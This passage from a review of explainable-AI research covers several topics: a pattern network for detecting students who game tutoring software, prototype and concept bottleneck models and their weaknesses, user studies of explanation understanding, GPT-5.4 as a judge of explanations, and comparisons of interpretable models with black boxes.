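The layer then applies a steep S-shaped function centred on 0.99, which turns 1.0 into almost 1 and 0.8 into almost 0, so student A matches the pattern and student B doesn't. A filter with one miss could reach 0.99 only with at least 100 positive weights, and the largest filter in the final network has 18. One complete match is enough for the network to predict gaming. Cells where the filter has a 0 make no difference, so a pattern can't require something to be absent unless a feature already records the absence, such as "did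 not read the error message".

The penalties and the steep function eventually stopped the network from learning, so Pinto and Paquette restarted training at intervals, resetting the empty and least precise filters each time. They collected the results of 50 rounds. Of 102,400 filters, 25,981 were precise enough to keep, but only 1,359 of these were distinct. Removing every filter that only added requirements to a more general one left 210. The final network uses the 132 that worked best.

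### What the network gains and loses

Only about 6% of the sequences show gaming, so a program that never predicted it would be right about 94% of the time. The network is right 90.9% of the time on the test data. Pinto and Paquette therefore rely mainly on *kappa*, which measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

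| | Network | Expert patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 132 | 13 |
| Average positive features per pattern | 12.0 | 4.9 (three-action patterns) |
| Kappa on training data | 0.541 | 0.430 |
| Kappa on test data | 0.319 | 0.330 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| Share of gaming that was found | 42.2% | 52.8% |

The network performed nearly as well as the expert patterns on the test data. It did better than an early machine-learning model (kappa 0.218) but worse than an ensemble that used features based on the expert's reasoning (0.376). The most accurate model on these data was therefore one of the less readable ones, but the difference is moderate, and nobody has shown that it would hold for other students. About two thirds of the network's flags are wrong, so a teacher should treat a flag from any of these models as a reason to look more closely.

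Pinto and Paquette conclude from the test result that the network didn't overfit. But its kappa fell by 0.222 between the training and test data, more than twice the fall for the expert patterns. Some of the 132 patterns probably describe coincidences in the training data.

The filters contain every weight the model learned, so their explanatory potential is 100%. When a student is flagged, a single matching pattern is a true and sufficient reason. The student can also see what would have broken the match, although she might still have matched another pattern. Some filters differ in only two cells.

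The explanation of the whole network is much longer. With 12 features in each of 132 patterns, it contains about 1,584 conditions, compared with about 66 for the expert's 13 patterns. A teacher who asks why the network did *not* flag a student needs all 132 patterns, because the reason is that none of them matched. A person could do the arithmetic for any one pattern, but few could keep the whole set in mind. The network's explanation is therefore more clearly faithful than intelligible.

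The network also didn't recover any of the expert's patterns. Turning a learned filter into an expert pattern means switching an average of 13.5 cells between 0 and 1. About seven of these switches are unavoidable because the learned filters are so much larger, but the rest are needed because the two require different features. The learned filters may capture real signs of gaming that the expert overlooked, or combinations that just happen to occur together in these data. A readable filter shows which features the network uses, but not whether they are good evidence of gaming.

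Pinto and Paquette suggest presenting a pattern as a grid, a list or a paragraph written by a language model. The paragraph would be the easiest for a teacher to read, but someone would have to check it against the filter, since a language model can add or omit a condition. The paper doesn't test whether readers understand any of these formats, though Pinto and Paquette planned to do so with a questionnaire.

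### Features that mean something to the reader

The filters are readable only because earlier researchers turned the students' clicks into meaningful features. They asked an expert to think aloud while examining sequences of actions, then based the features on what the expert noticed. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that many applications have no such features. If the rows of the grid held raw click times or another network's outputs, the weights would still be 0 or 1 and the matching would work the same way, but a teacher would learn nothing from a matching pattern.

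Even a named feature can be unclear. One of the network's explanations includes "guessing step", but a teacher can't judge whether the flag is fair without knowing what the program counts as a guess. If it counts any quick wrong answer, it may treat a student who misread the question as guessing. Like the labels for the score M, these definitions have to be part of the explanation.

The problem is greater with photographs, whose raw features are the colours of individual pixels. A person could not learn from a list of pixel weights why a model classified a bird as a sparrow. Researchers have therefore designed networks that convert the pixels into something more meaningful before making a prediction. Prototype networks use pieces of other photographs, and concept bottleneck models use named properties. In both, the part that does the conversion is still a black box.

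### Prototype networks

A *prototype network* classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Rudin, who helped develop the best-known example, ProtoPNet, likens this to how people explain such decisions, by pointing to a bird's head or throat and saying what it resembles. She says the explanations are the network's actual computations, and reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

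Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe three stages. First, an ordinary image network converts the photograph into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers, with each vector describing one region. The second stage compares each vector z with a set of prototypes. A prototype p is also a vector, and training sets it equal to the vector of a real patch from a training photograph so that people can look at that patch. The similarity score is

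s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69 and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The third stage takes the highest score for each prototype and combines these scores to choose a species. The explanation shows the reader the prototypes with the highest scores, together with the matching parts of the photograph.

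This explanation assumes that people see two patches as similar if the patches have similar vectors, and vice versa. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both assumptions on photographs of 200 bird species.

For the first, they altered the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, choosing changes that would make the network find a prototype in the wrong place. In one photograph, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. After the changes, it matched the same prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach, although people could see no difference and the predicted species was still correct. The researchers then tried to move the match for any of the five strongest prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

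Such changes are unlikely to occur by accident, because the researchers calculated them for the purpose. In their other experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, they saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint marks that people barely notice. A hospital might create a similar difference by collecting images of one disease from one clinic and of another disease from elsewhere. The networks classified 80% to 82% of the test photographs correctly when these had the same pattern of compression. On the uncompressed originals, accuracy was only 45% to 50%, and the similarity scores also fell sharply.

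The compression marks clearly mattered to the prediction, but the explanation still showed the reader two patches of feathers. In Rizzo et al.'s terms, the evidence is correct, because the network did compute a high similarity, but it is false to interpret this as meaning that the feathers look alike. A prototype network can therefore mislead people even when no post-hoc method is used. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they point out that flaws are easier to notice in pictures of birds than in medical images.

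They also tried two remedies. Training on deliberately altered photographs reduced the first attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but the networks' accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing random training photographs of every species sacrificed much less accuracy, and the networks correctly classified between 74% and 78% of both compressed and original photographs. It also made the similarity scores steadier, though not perfectly so. This second remedy works only if the developer already suspects the misleading cue.

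### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* makes its prediction in two steps. A first network estimates whether certain named properties, or *concepts*, are present, and a second network uses these estimates to make the prediction. With x for the input, g for the first network and h for the second, the prediction is

ŷ = h(g(x))

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that uses a patient's movement data to predict whether the patient has Parkinson's disease. One of its concepts is "increased tremors". A doctor can read the concepts and correct them. If the model has missed a tremor, she changes that value and the second network makes a new prediction. Researchers call this kind of correction an *intervention*.

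The concepts explain only the second step, because the network that detects the tremor is a black box. They explain that step properly only if each concept carries only the information its name suggests. Most such models represent each concept as a probability, called a *soft* concept, which can also carry other information, a problem researchers call *leakage*.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with pictures of handwritten digits. They gave a concept bottleneck model two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five, and had it predict whether the digit was odd or even. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always "no". A model that used only those answers could do no better than chance, or 50%, but the concept bottleneck model was right 69% of the time.

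The extra information came from the exact probabilities. Suppose the first network gives one picture a 4% probability of being a five and another a 0.1% probability (invented figures). Both mean "no", but the difference shows that the first picture looks more like a five, and the second network can use such differences to guess the digit. Leakage occurred even though the researchers had trained the first network before the second one existed. It also occurred with random, meaningless concepts.

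In another experiment, they created data with three independent yes-or-no properties. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of the properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two of the three. They measured its performance by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. Without leakage, the best possible score is 0.875. Half the "yes" cases have both known properties and half have one, while half the "no" cases have one and half have neither, so the ranking is correct in three quarters of the comparisons and tied in the other quarter (0.75 + 0.125). A network given only the true values of the two known properties scored exactly that. The concept bottleneck model scored 0.999 because, during training, its two concepts had also come to encode information about the third property.

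A reader of this model would think that two properties had produced an almost perfect prediction, and might also overestimate how much one of them mattered. For the same reason, a doctor who sees that the tremor concept strongly predicts Parkinson's can't conclude that tremors themselves predict it. The name "increased tremors" is then a false interpretation of the number, as "similar feathers" was for the prototype network.

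### Removing the hidden information or using it

The obvious remedy is to round each probability to yes or no, which makes it a *hard* concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on datasets where the concepts were useless by design, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Rounding isn't a complete fix, however, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about simple images. Other remedies did worse in their experiments. Giving the model spare outputs for missing concepts didn't stop the named ones from carrying extra information. Removing correlations between concepts also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still be closely related. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it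 completely.

More recent work tries to measure leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use *mutual information*, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it and Y the outcome, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the experiment with digits, the right-hand side is zero, because an answer that is always "no" gives no information about whether a digit is odd. Any information about oddness in the model's concepts is therefore leakage. Parisini and colleagues use one score to measure this kind of leakage and another to measure the information that one concept carries about the others. Their scores predicted better than earlier measures how well models would respond to interventions. They identify four main causes of leakage: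 concept representations that can hold too much information, missing concepts, an unsuitable second network, and training that puts too little weight on getting the concepts right. They recommend that developers measure leakage before relying on a model's concepts.

Missing concepts are the hardest of these causes to remove, because experts rarely know every relevant property in advance, and labelling each one is expensive. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, concludes that developers should allow some leakage and control it. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the named concepts lack while keeping the information about each concept in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective. The term measures the model's error after all the concepts have been set to their true values:

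L_int = average of L_y( h(g(x) with the true concepts c inserted), y )

L_y is the usual prediction error. To reduce L_int, a model must predict well from the corrected concepts together with whatever other information it has kept.

He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model was free of leakage by the usual standards. The other added 500 unnamed outputs to the same 22 concepts, and he trained it with the new term.

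| | Without leakage | With 500 unnamed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept accuracy (chance = 50, perfect = 100) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The model with unnamed outputs also responded better to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different starting points, shared 4.5. Without the new term, the leaky model shared only 2.0. He concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

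That conclusion is too strong. The five largest weights show which concepts matter most to each model, but not how much the 500 unnamed outputs contribute together. The gain of almost 26 percentage points has to come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't contain, so a reader who sees only the concepts can't tell why the model got those birds right. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. But the concepts completely determine that model's predictions. It is wrong more than half the time because the concepts aren't enough to identify the bird's true species.

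His experiment is also evidence in the dispute about accuracy. It used photographs, the kind of data for which Rudin now accepts that complex networks do best, and the more readable model was far less accurate. The drop in accuracy depends on the list of concepts, however, and a more complete list would reduce it.

Whether benign leakage is acceptable depends on what the reader needs to do. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, and the model may encode signs of spread in its value for the grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too. Espinosa Zarlenga's method is meant to prevent this by keeping the two separate, which would make the correction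 safer. But the clinician still couldn't see the model's estimate of whether the cancer had spread, so she couldn't notice if it was wrong.

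## Testing whether readers understand an explanation

Anyone can check that the 132 patterns in Pinto and Paquette's network are what it actually uses to flag a student. But researchers have to test people to find out whether a teacher could use those patterns to predict which students the network will flag.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three levels, which both Pinto and Paquette and Stefanowski use:

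- In *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do a real task. For example, researchers give instructors a dashboard that explains a model's estimates and observe how well they then help their students.
- In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. They are often laypeople.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher calculates some property of the explanation, such as its length.

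Studies of real tasks cost the most. Calculations cost the least and, according to Stefanowski, are the most common method in the literature. But even in a study of real tasks, better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. Pinto and Paquette expect some simplified tasks to give better evidence of faithfulness. They think calculations can measure stability but can assess intelligibility only indirectly.

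| Method | What the participant sees and does | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Sees several explanations and picks the best | Plausibility, roughly |
| Forward simulation | Sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the model's output | Faithfulness and intelligibility together |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says which change to the input would change the output | Faithfulness and intelligibility together |
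| Satisfaction rating | Reads explanations and says how far they agree with statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" | The reader's opinion, but none of the criteria directly |
| Sparsity count | No participant: the researcher counts the features, rules or conditions in the explanation | Intelligibility, indirectly |

A sparsity count doesn't depend on what the reader knows. For example, the count for the network's patterns would stay the same if somebody replaced every feature name with a code number.

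Pinto and Paquette use people to measure faithfulness, while Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement out of such tests. That advice applies more clearly to forced choice and ratings than to simulation tests. In a simulation test, the researcher compares people's predictions with the model's actual outputs, and nobody judges whether the explanation looks right.

### A questionnaire without feature names

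Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire for an earlier version of their network. Participants see the grid for one student's five actions beside the smaller grids for the network's patterns, with coloured cells in place of 1s. Codes from v01 to v24 replace the names of the 24 features.

In the forward simulation, participants say whether the network would label the sequence as gaming and, if so, which pattern it matches. In the counterfactual simulation, they also see the network's label and choose the one change that would reverse it, from options such as "add v07 to action 2". They rate their confidence in each answer.

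In an invented example, a pattern requires v03 and v11 in its first column, v07 in its second, and v07 and v15 in its third. A student's first three actions contain all of these except v15. If nothing else matches, the correct forward answer is "not gaming", and adding v15 to action 3 would change it to "gaming". To rule out other matches, the participant must also compare the pattern with actions 2 to 4 and 3 to 5, then do the same for every other pattern. For the 132 patterns of the 2025 network, that would take 396 comparisons in total.

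People can also score well by guessing. The 2025 network flags only about 8% of sequences, so a person who always answered "not gaming" would be right about 92% of the time on a random sample. Asking which pattern matched makes guessing harder, but only for sequences that the network flags.

Pinto and Paquette treat the share of correct answers as a measure of both intelligibility and faithfulness. If people aren't guessing, a high score requires both, but a lower score doesn't show which one is lacking. Suppose a simplified rule matches a black box's output in 90% of cases, and readers apply the rule correctly in 80%. With two possible outputs and independent errors, readers predict the black box's output correctly in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). They would also score 74% if the rule matched in 80% of cases and they applied it correctly in 90%. A developer who sees only the score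 can't tell whether to improve the rule or present it more clearly.

She could find out by marking each answer twice, once against what the explanation implies and once against what the model did. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses a similar idea for explanations written by language models. Annotators decide which answer, if any, the explanation logically implies for a changed version of the question. Simulation precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's real ones. The strict definition of the task is meant to reduce disagreement between annotators, so that a low score is more likely to mean that the explanation is false.

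The grids of the 2025 network contain all its weights, so they are faithful regardless of who reads them. Any mistakes participants made with these grids would have to come from how they read them, so the questionnaire would measure only how intelligible the grids are.

The questionnaire would measure a limited kind of intelligibility, because people can match the cells without knowing what the network is for. Participants do read an introduction to gaming, but they could answer equally well if they thought the grids described something unrelated. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge this, and add that nobody can judge plausibility without feature names and that they didn't design the questionnaire for any particular group of readers. Neither their 2024 paper nor their 2025 paper on the network reports any questionnaire results.

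Hiding feature names can keep participants from relying on their own ideas about matters such as crime rates instead of on the explanation. Participants did this when Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tried out a test with named features, so the researchers replaced the names with codes. Their model, a neural network, used five features to classify Boston apartments as low, medium or high in price. Of the 46 participants, all with technical backgrounds, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. They studied explanations for three apartments, then answered questions about new ones, such as which two features most influenced the "low price" class.

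Participants understood SHAP significantly less well when an apartment was close to the boundary between two classes. With both methods, they predicted the model's behavior better after seeing explanations of its mistakes and of counterfactual cases. This suggests that developers should show readers some of a model's errors as well as its successes. But every participant received one of the two kinds of explanation, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done without any.

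### When the explanation gives away the answer

Forward simulation doesn't test understanding if the explanation contains the output. The table of SHAP contributions for the failing student ends with a predicted risk of 70%, so anyone who saw it could give the model's prediction without understanding the model. Deleting the last line wouldn't help, because SHAP contributions add up to the output and the reader could do the sum. An explanation consisting only of the word "fail" would give readers a perfect score without explaining anything.

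Researchers can avoid this by explaining some cases and testing people on others, as Jalali and colleagues did. Participants then have to apply what they have learned about the model to a new case. Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire avoids the problem by using patterns that describe the whole network and don't depend on the output for a particular sequence.

Another solution is to ask about a changed input and to measure how well people would predict without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this for models that answer questions. The original question is x, the model's answer is y, the explanation of that answer is e, and the changed question is x′. A predictor P makes two predictions of the model's answer to x′:

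Phase 1: P(x, y, x′)

Phase 2: P(x, y, e, x′)

If P is right in 60% of cases in the first phase and 75% in the second, the measured benefit of the explanation is 15 percentage points. The first phase is needed because the model may often give the same answer to both questions, and P could then do well just by repeating y. If P is a person, however, the second prediction may improve because they have had longer to think. Researchers could check this with a group that predicts twice without an explanation.

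### Choosing the explanation that looks best

Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than testing whether they understand it. Stefanowski reports an online survey that 148 people completed for Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis. Respondents saw photographs of familiar animals, each with up to six heat maps explaining an image classifier's answer. They picked up to two maps as the best without knowing which method had produced each one. When their choices were converted into points, ProtoPNet, the prototype network, received 1,045, ACE, which looks for visual concepts, received 763, and RISE, which samples random parts of the image, received 643.

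Respondents also said which parts of each animal mattered most for recognising it. Those who named the stripes of a tiger or zebra tended to prefer ProtoPNet, and those who named an elephant's trunk tended to prefer ACE. People who choose a map because it highlights the stripes are judging its plausibility. The classifier might have relied on the grass behind the zebra, and we could not tell this from their choices. ProtoPNet's popularity is therefore no evidence that its explanations are true, and Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with birds give a reason to doubt them.

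The result also depended on presentation and on who answered the survey. The maps looked so different that they confused people in pilot tests, so Frackowiak had to redraw them in a common style. Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while novices preferred ACE. A survey with more novices might have had a different winner.

### Placebo explanations

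A *placebic* explanation looks like an explanation but gives the reader no new information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compares placebic explanations with *actionable* ones, which contain information people can use in later cases.

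Online workers solved chess puzzles involving two tactics, forks and pins. In up to ten practice puzzles, a program recommended the right move whenever a participant made a wrong one. One group received no explanation, another received placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants then had up to five test puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a person who needed three moves and 20 seconds got 0.129.

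In a second study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants decided when fictional Americans should start drawing Social Security pensions to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice scenarios, they saw the best ages. A placebic explanation would add only that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run. An actionable one would say that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. The test consisted of ten more scenarios without explanations.

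| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: people in the test analysis | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Chess: average test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pensions: people | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Pensions: average test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both studies, people did significantly better after actionable explanations than after placebic ones (p = 0.024 for chess and 0.0025 for pensions). The advantage over no explanation is less certain. It wasn't significant for chess, and for pensions it was significant for the bonus participants earned for accuracy (p = 0.036) but not for their average error (p = 0.073), which was only about four months smaller. The chess results are also weaker evidence because the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes.

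Satisfaction ratings did not show which explanations had helped. In the chess study, no rating differed significantly between groups, but with about 30 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. In the pension study, an equivalence test showed that the placebic and actionable groups' satisfaction with the program differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

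Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on people's opinions without also measuring performance. Their evidence is stronger for satisfaction than for other opinions. Two of the three statements in the satisfaction rating were about enjoying the program or working with it. For the statements about whether the explanations had helped, the researchers could show neither that the groups differed nor that they were equal. People who gave higher ratings for helpfulness also made smaller errors (r = −0.32), so these ratings may partly indicate who has learned something. But people who did well may simply have given higher ratings, which is how the researchers interpret the correlation.

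In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and measured whether people had learned to solve the problems. Participants weren't asked to predict a machine-learning model's output. These experiments don't test faithfulness, because an explanation may teach chess well and still be wrong about how a program chose its move.

People can also overestimate how well they understand a system. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen inadequate local explanations thought they understood the system, then rated their understanding lower after a test. But people who do well on a test of understanding may not make better decisions. According to Shymanski and colleagues, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither people's opinions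 nor tests of their understanding predict well how people and a system will perform together.

### Whether readers understand the features

A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her "income" and "character" were too low. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) use this example in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* to show that a single unclear feature can make an explanation fail. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. They therefore developed a questionnaire that assesses how understandable each feature is, one at a time, before anyone builds a model.

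People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Numerical features have eight statements and categorical features have nine. Most are about what the feature means and how it is measured, such as "I know what this feature measures". The last three are about how the feature relates to the outcome, such as "I think that the feature is important for the outcome".

To choose the statements, the researchers consulted experts and laypeople and then recruited 1,440 participants. Each participant rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The researchers used half of the participants' responses to find groups of statements that people answer similarly, and the other half to check the result. The same two groups appeared in both halves, and treating all the statements as a single group fitted the data much worse.

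This result is relevant to Pinto and Paquette's claim that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible. The statements about meaning are close to intelligibility, and those about the outcome are close to plausibility. In the second half of the sample, the correlation between the two groups of statements was 0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categories, so people distinguished somewhat between understanding a feature and thinking that a model should use it. This is some evidence that intelligibility doesn't strictly depend on plausibility, although it concerns single features and not whole explanations.

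It also means developers should be careful about combining the two groups into one score. One of the statements is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". An applicant may know exactly what a postcode is but object to a bank using it, and her objection would lower the postcode's understandability score. When a focus group suggested asking about fairness and bias, the researchers rejected the idea because it wasn't about understanding.

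The scale measures whether people think they understand a feature. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether people do understand it, and Chromik and colleagues' experiment shows why this matters. Rossberg and colleagues hope that developers will use the scores during training so that models rely more on features people understand. They also consider removing poorly understood features from the explanation after training. The bank's applicant would then read only about her income, although her "character" had also counted against her. They accept that such an explanation would be less authentic, and by Pinto and Paquette's criteria it would be more intelligible but less faithful.

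### Language models as judges

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, tried using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to rate explanations. They gave it each explanation with a description of the prediction task, the type of model and the explanation method, and told it to answer as a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. GPT-5.4 rated eight qualities from 1 to 7, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much an explanation helps a person take the right next step). The researchers collected 17,252 sets of ratings.

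Forty-eight people rated explanations of predictions about whether a telephone company's customer would leave. The researchers compared people's average ratings with GPT-5.4's for four text explanations on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of ratings. The rank correlation was 0.693, where 1 would mean that both sets of 32 ratings were in the same order. The two ratings in a pair differed by 0.87 points on average.

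The overall correlation may make GPT-5.4 look better at choosing between explanations than it is. Across the whole study, it gave much higher ratings for clarity (5.70 on average) than for actionability (2.89). If people also think that explanations are generally clearer than they are actionable, the two sets of ratings will be correlated even if they disagree about which explanation is best. The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem:

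| Quality | Rank correlation between people and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | 1.000 |
| Transparency | 1.000 |
| Faithfulness | 0.800 |
| Interpretability | 0.632 |
| Clarity | 0.389 |
| Actionability | −0.894 |

Each of these figures is based on only four explanations. Two random orderings of four items match exactly one time in 24, so even a perfect correlation is weak evidence, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory. The result for actionability, the quality closest to usefulness, is still worrying because GPT-5.4 tended to give its highest ratings to the explanations that people found least helpful for deciding what to do. The comparison also averaged ratings over the four roles, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can predict the opinions of any one kind of reader.

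GPT-5.4 also couldn't run the models, so it couldn't check whether an explanation was true when rating its faithfulness. For SHAP and LIME, its faithfulness ratings were strongly correlated with measures of stability (up to 0.749) but barely related to deletion-test results (−0.127). The researchers suggest that the correlation with stability may partly reflect SHAP scoring higher than LIME on both. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, so GPT-5.4's ratings may also have reflected their reputations. The human participants didn't test the models either, so their agreement with GPT-5.4 about faithfulness doesn't show that either was right.

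Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen large numbers of explanations before studies with people, not to replace those studies. But a language model that imitates people's ratings well may also share their weaknesses. In the pension study, people were as satisfied with a program that gave them empty ("placebic") explanations as with one that gave them useful ("actionable") ones. Researchers could test a language model for this weakness by having it rate both sets of explanations and seeing whether it rates the placebic ones lower.

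## Experiments that compare interpretable models with black boxes

If interpretable models are easier to understand, people who see one should do better on tests of understanding than people who see a black box. Several teams have tested this. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested people who work in education and property (*It's Just Not That Simple*, 2022). Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had online workers estimate apartment prices (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Kim, Meister and colleagues used photographs (*HIVE*, 2021), and Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched data scientists look for faults in a dataset (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020).

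The teams used different kinds of black box:

| Study | Interpretable model | Black box | What people saw of the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Linear model with visible weights | Linear model with hidden weights | Features and predictions |
| Bell and colleagues | Linear model or decision tree | Random forest, an ensemble of trees | Ranking of the features, with or without SHAP charts |
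| Kim and colleagues | Three image classifiers designed to be readable | Ordinary image network | Grad-CAM heat maps |
| Kaur and colleagues | Additive model | Another ensemble of trees | SHAP charts |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team changed only the presentation of the model, so any difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't comes from seeing them. But their black box was the same simple model with its weights hidden, rather than a complex one. The other three teams compared different models with different displays, so a difference in their results could come from the model or the display.

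### Predicting the model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used apartment sales on New York's Upper West Side. One version of their model had two features and added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. The other had eight features and was about equally accurate. Four groups of participants each got one of the two versions, with its weights either shown or hidden, and a fifth group had no model.

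In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the real prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups (p < 0.001). People who saw eight weights guessed least accurately, although a machine-learning model with eight weights is very small. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same results.

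Bell and colleagues ran two studies with 168 participants each. In one, people who worked in education saw models that predict whether Portuguese pupils will fail their final year. In the other, people who worked in property saw models that predict whether a house in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw a random forest and one interpretable model, in random order. The interpretable model was either a tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown with its formula. Every display ranked the model's features by overall importance, and slightly more than half of the participants also got SHAP charts with the forest.

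Participants then predicted each model's output for one pupil or house. The researchers analysed 160 answers for each kind of model in each study and found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes (p = 0.296 in both studies). They don't report a standardised effect size, but their test statistics show roughly how large the difference was. The test they used depends only on participants who were right about one model and wrong about the other. The figures imply 33 such participants in each study, split 20 to 13, which is a difference of about four percentage points. The data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 11 points, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to predict.

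Individual models also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the housing study, people predicted the output of the tree significantly better than that of the forest without SHAP (p < 0.001) or the linear model (p = 0.002). In the education study, people did best with the forest without SHAP. Whether a model counts as interpretable was therefore a poor guide to how well people could predict its output.

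Bell and colleagues also compared accuracy. In both studies, the best black box they trained was right for 89% of cases and the best interpretable model for 88%. The difference was larger among the quarter of houses that a model ranked highest, which is as many as the tax office could inspect. The best black box was right for 85% of those houses and the best interpretable model for 78%. But the forest that participants saw scored 78%, the same as the tree.

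Seeing inside a model did help in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on an algorithm for university admissions, cited in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024). Explanations that revealed the algorithm's inner workings improved people's scores on questions about it, although people didn't feel that they understood it better.

### Finding the most important feature

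Bell and colleagues also showed participants a case with the model's output and asked which feature mattered most to the model overall. For the pupils, the right answer was the first-year grade:

| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) |
| Linear model | 72 of 77 (94%) |
| Forest without SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) |
| Forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) |

The share of right answers was 86% for the interpretable models together and 92% for the forest, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.087). The tree did worst in the housing study too. Of the 76 people who saw it, 20 chose the grade of the house, compared with 71 of the 84 with the linear model and 75 of the 88 with the forest and SHAP. Of the others who saw the tree, 30 chose the size of the living area and 24 the size above ground.

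According to Bell and colleagues, people who saw a tree tended to choose the feature at its root (the first test in the diagram) or one at the end of a branch. They did this even though they also had the feature ranking, which gave the answer. Xuan and colleagues found the same tendency to choose the root.

The root is an understandable choice. In the small tree that predicts student failure, the root is the first test mark, which is the only mark the tree checks for every student. But importance is a different quantity, which Xuan and colleagues, for example, calculate from how well a feature's tests separate the outcomes in the training data. A feature that appears several times lower down can therefore be more important than the root, and the diagram doesn't show this directly. The property workers misunderstood importance and often disagreed about the tree's most important feature, but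 many could still follow the tree. They predicted its output better than the output of two of the other three systems.
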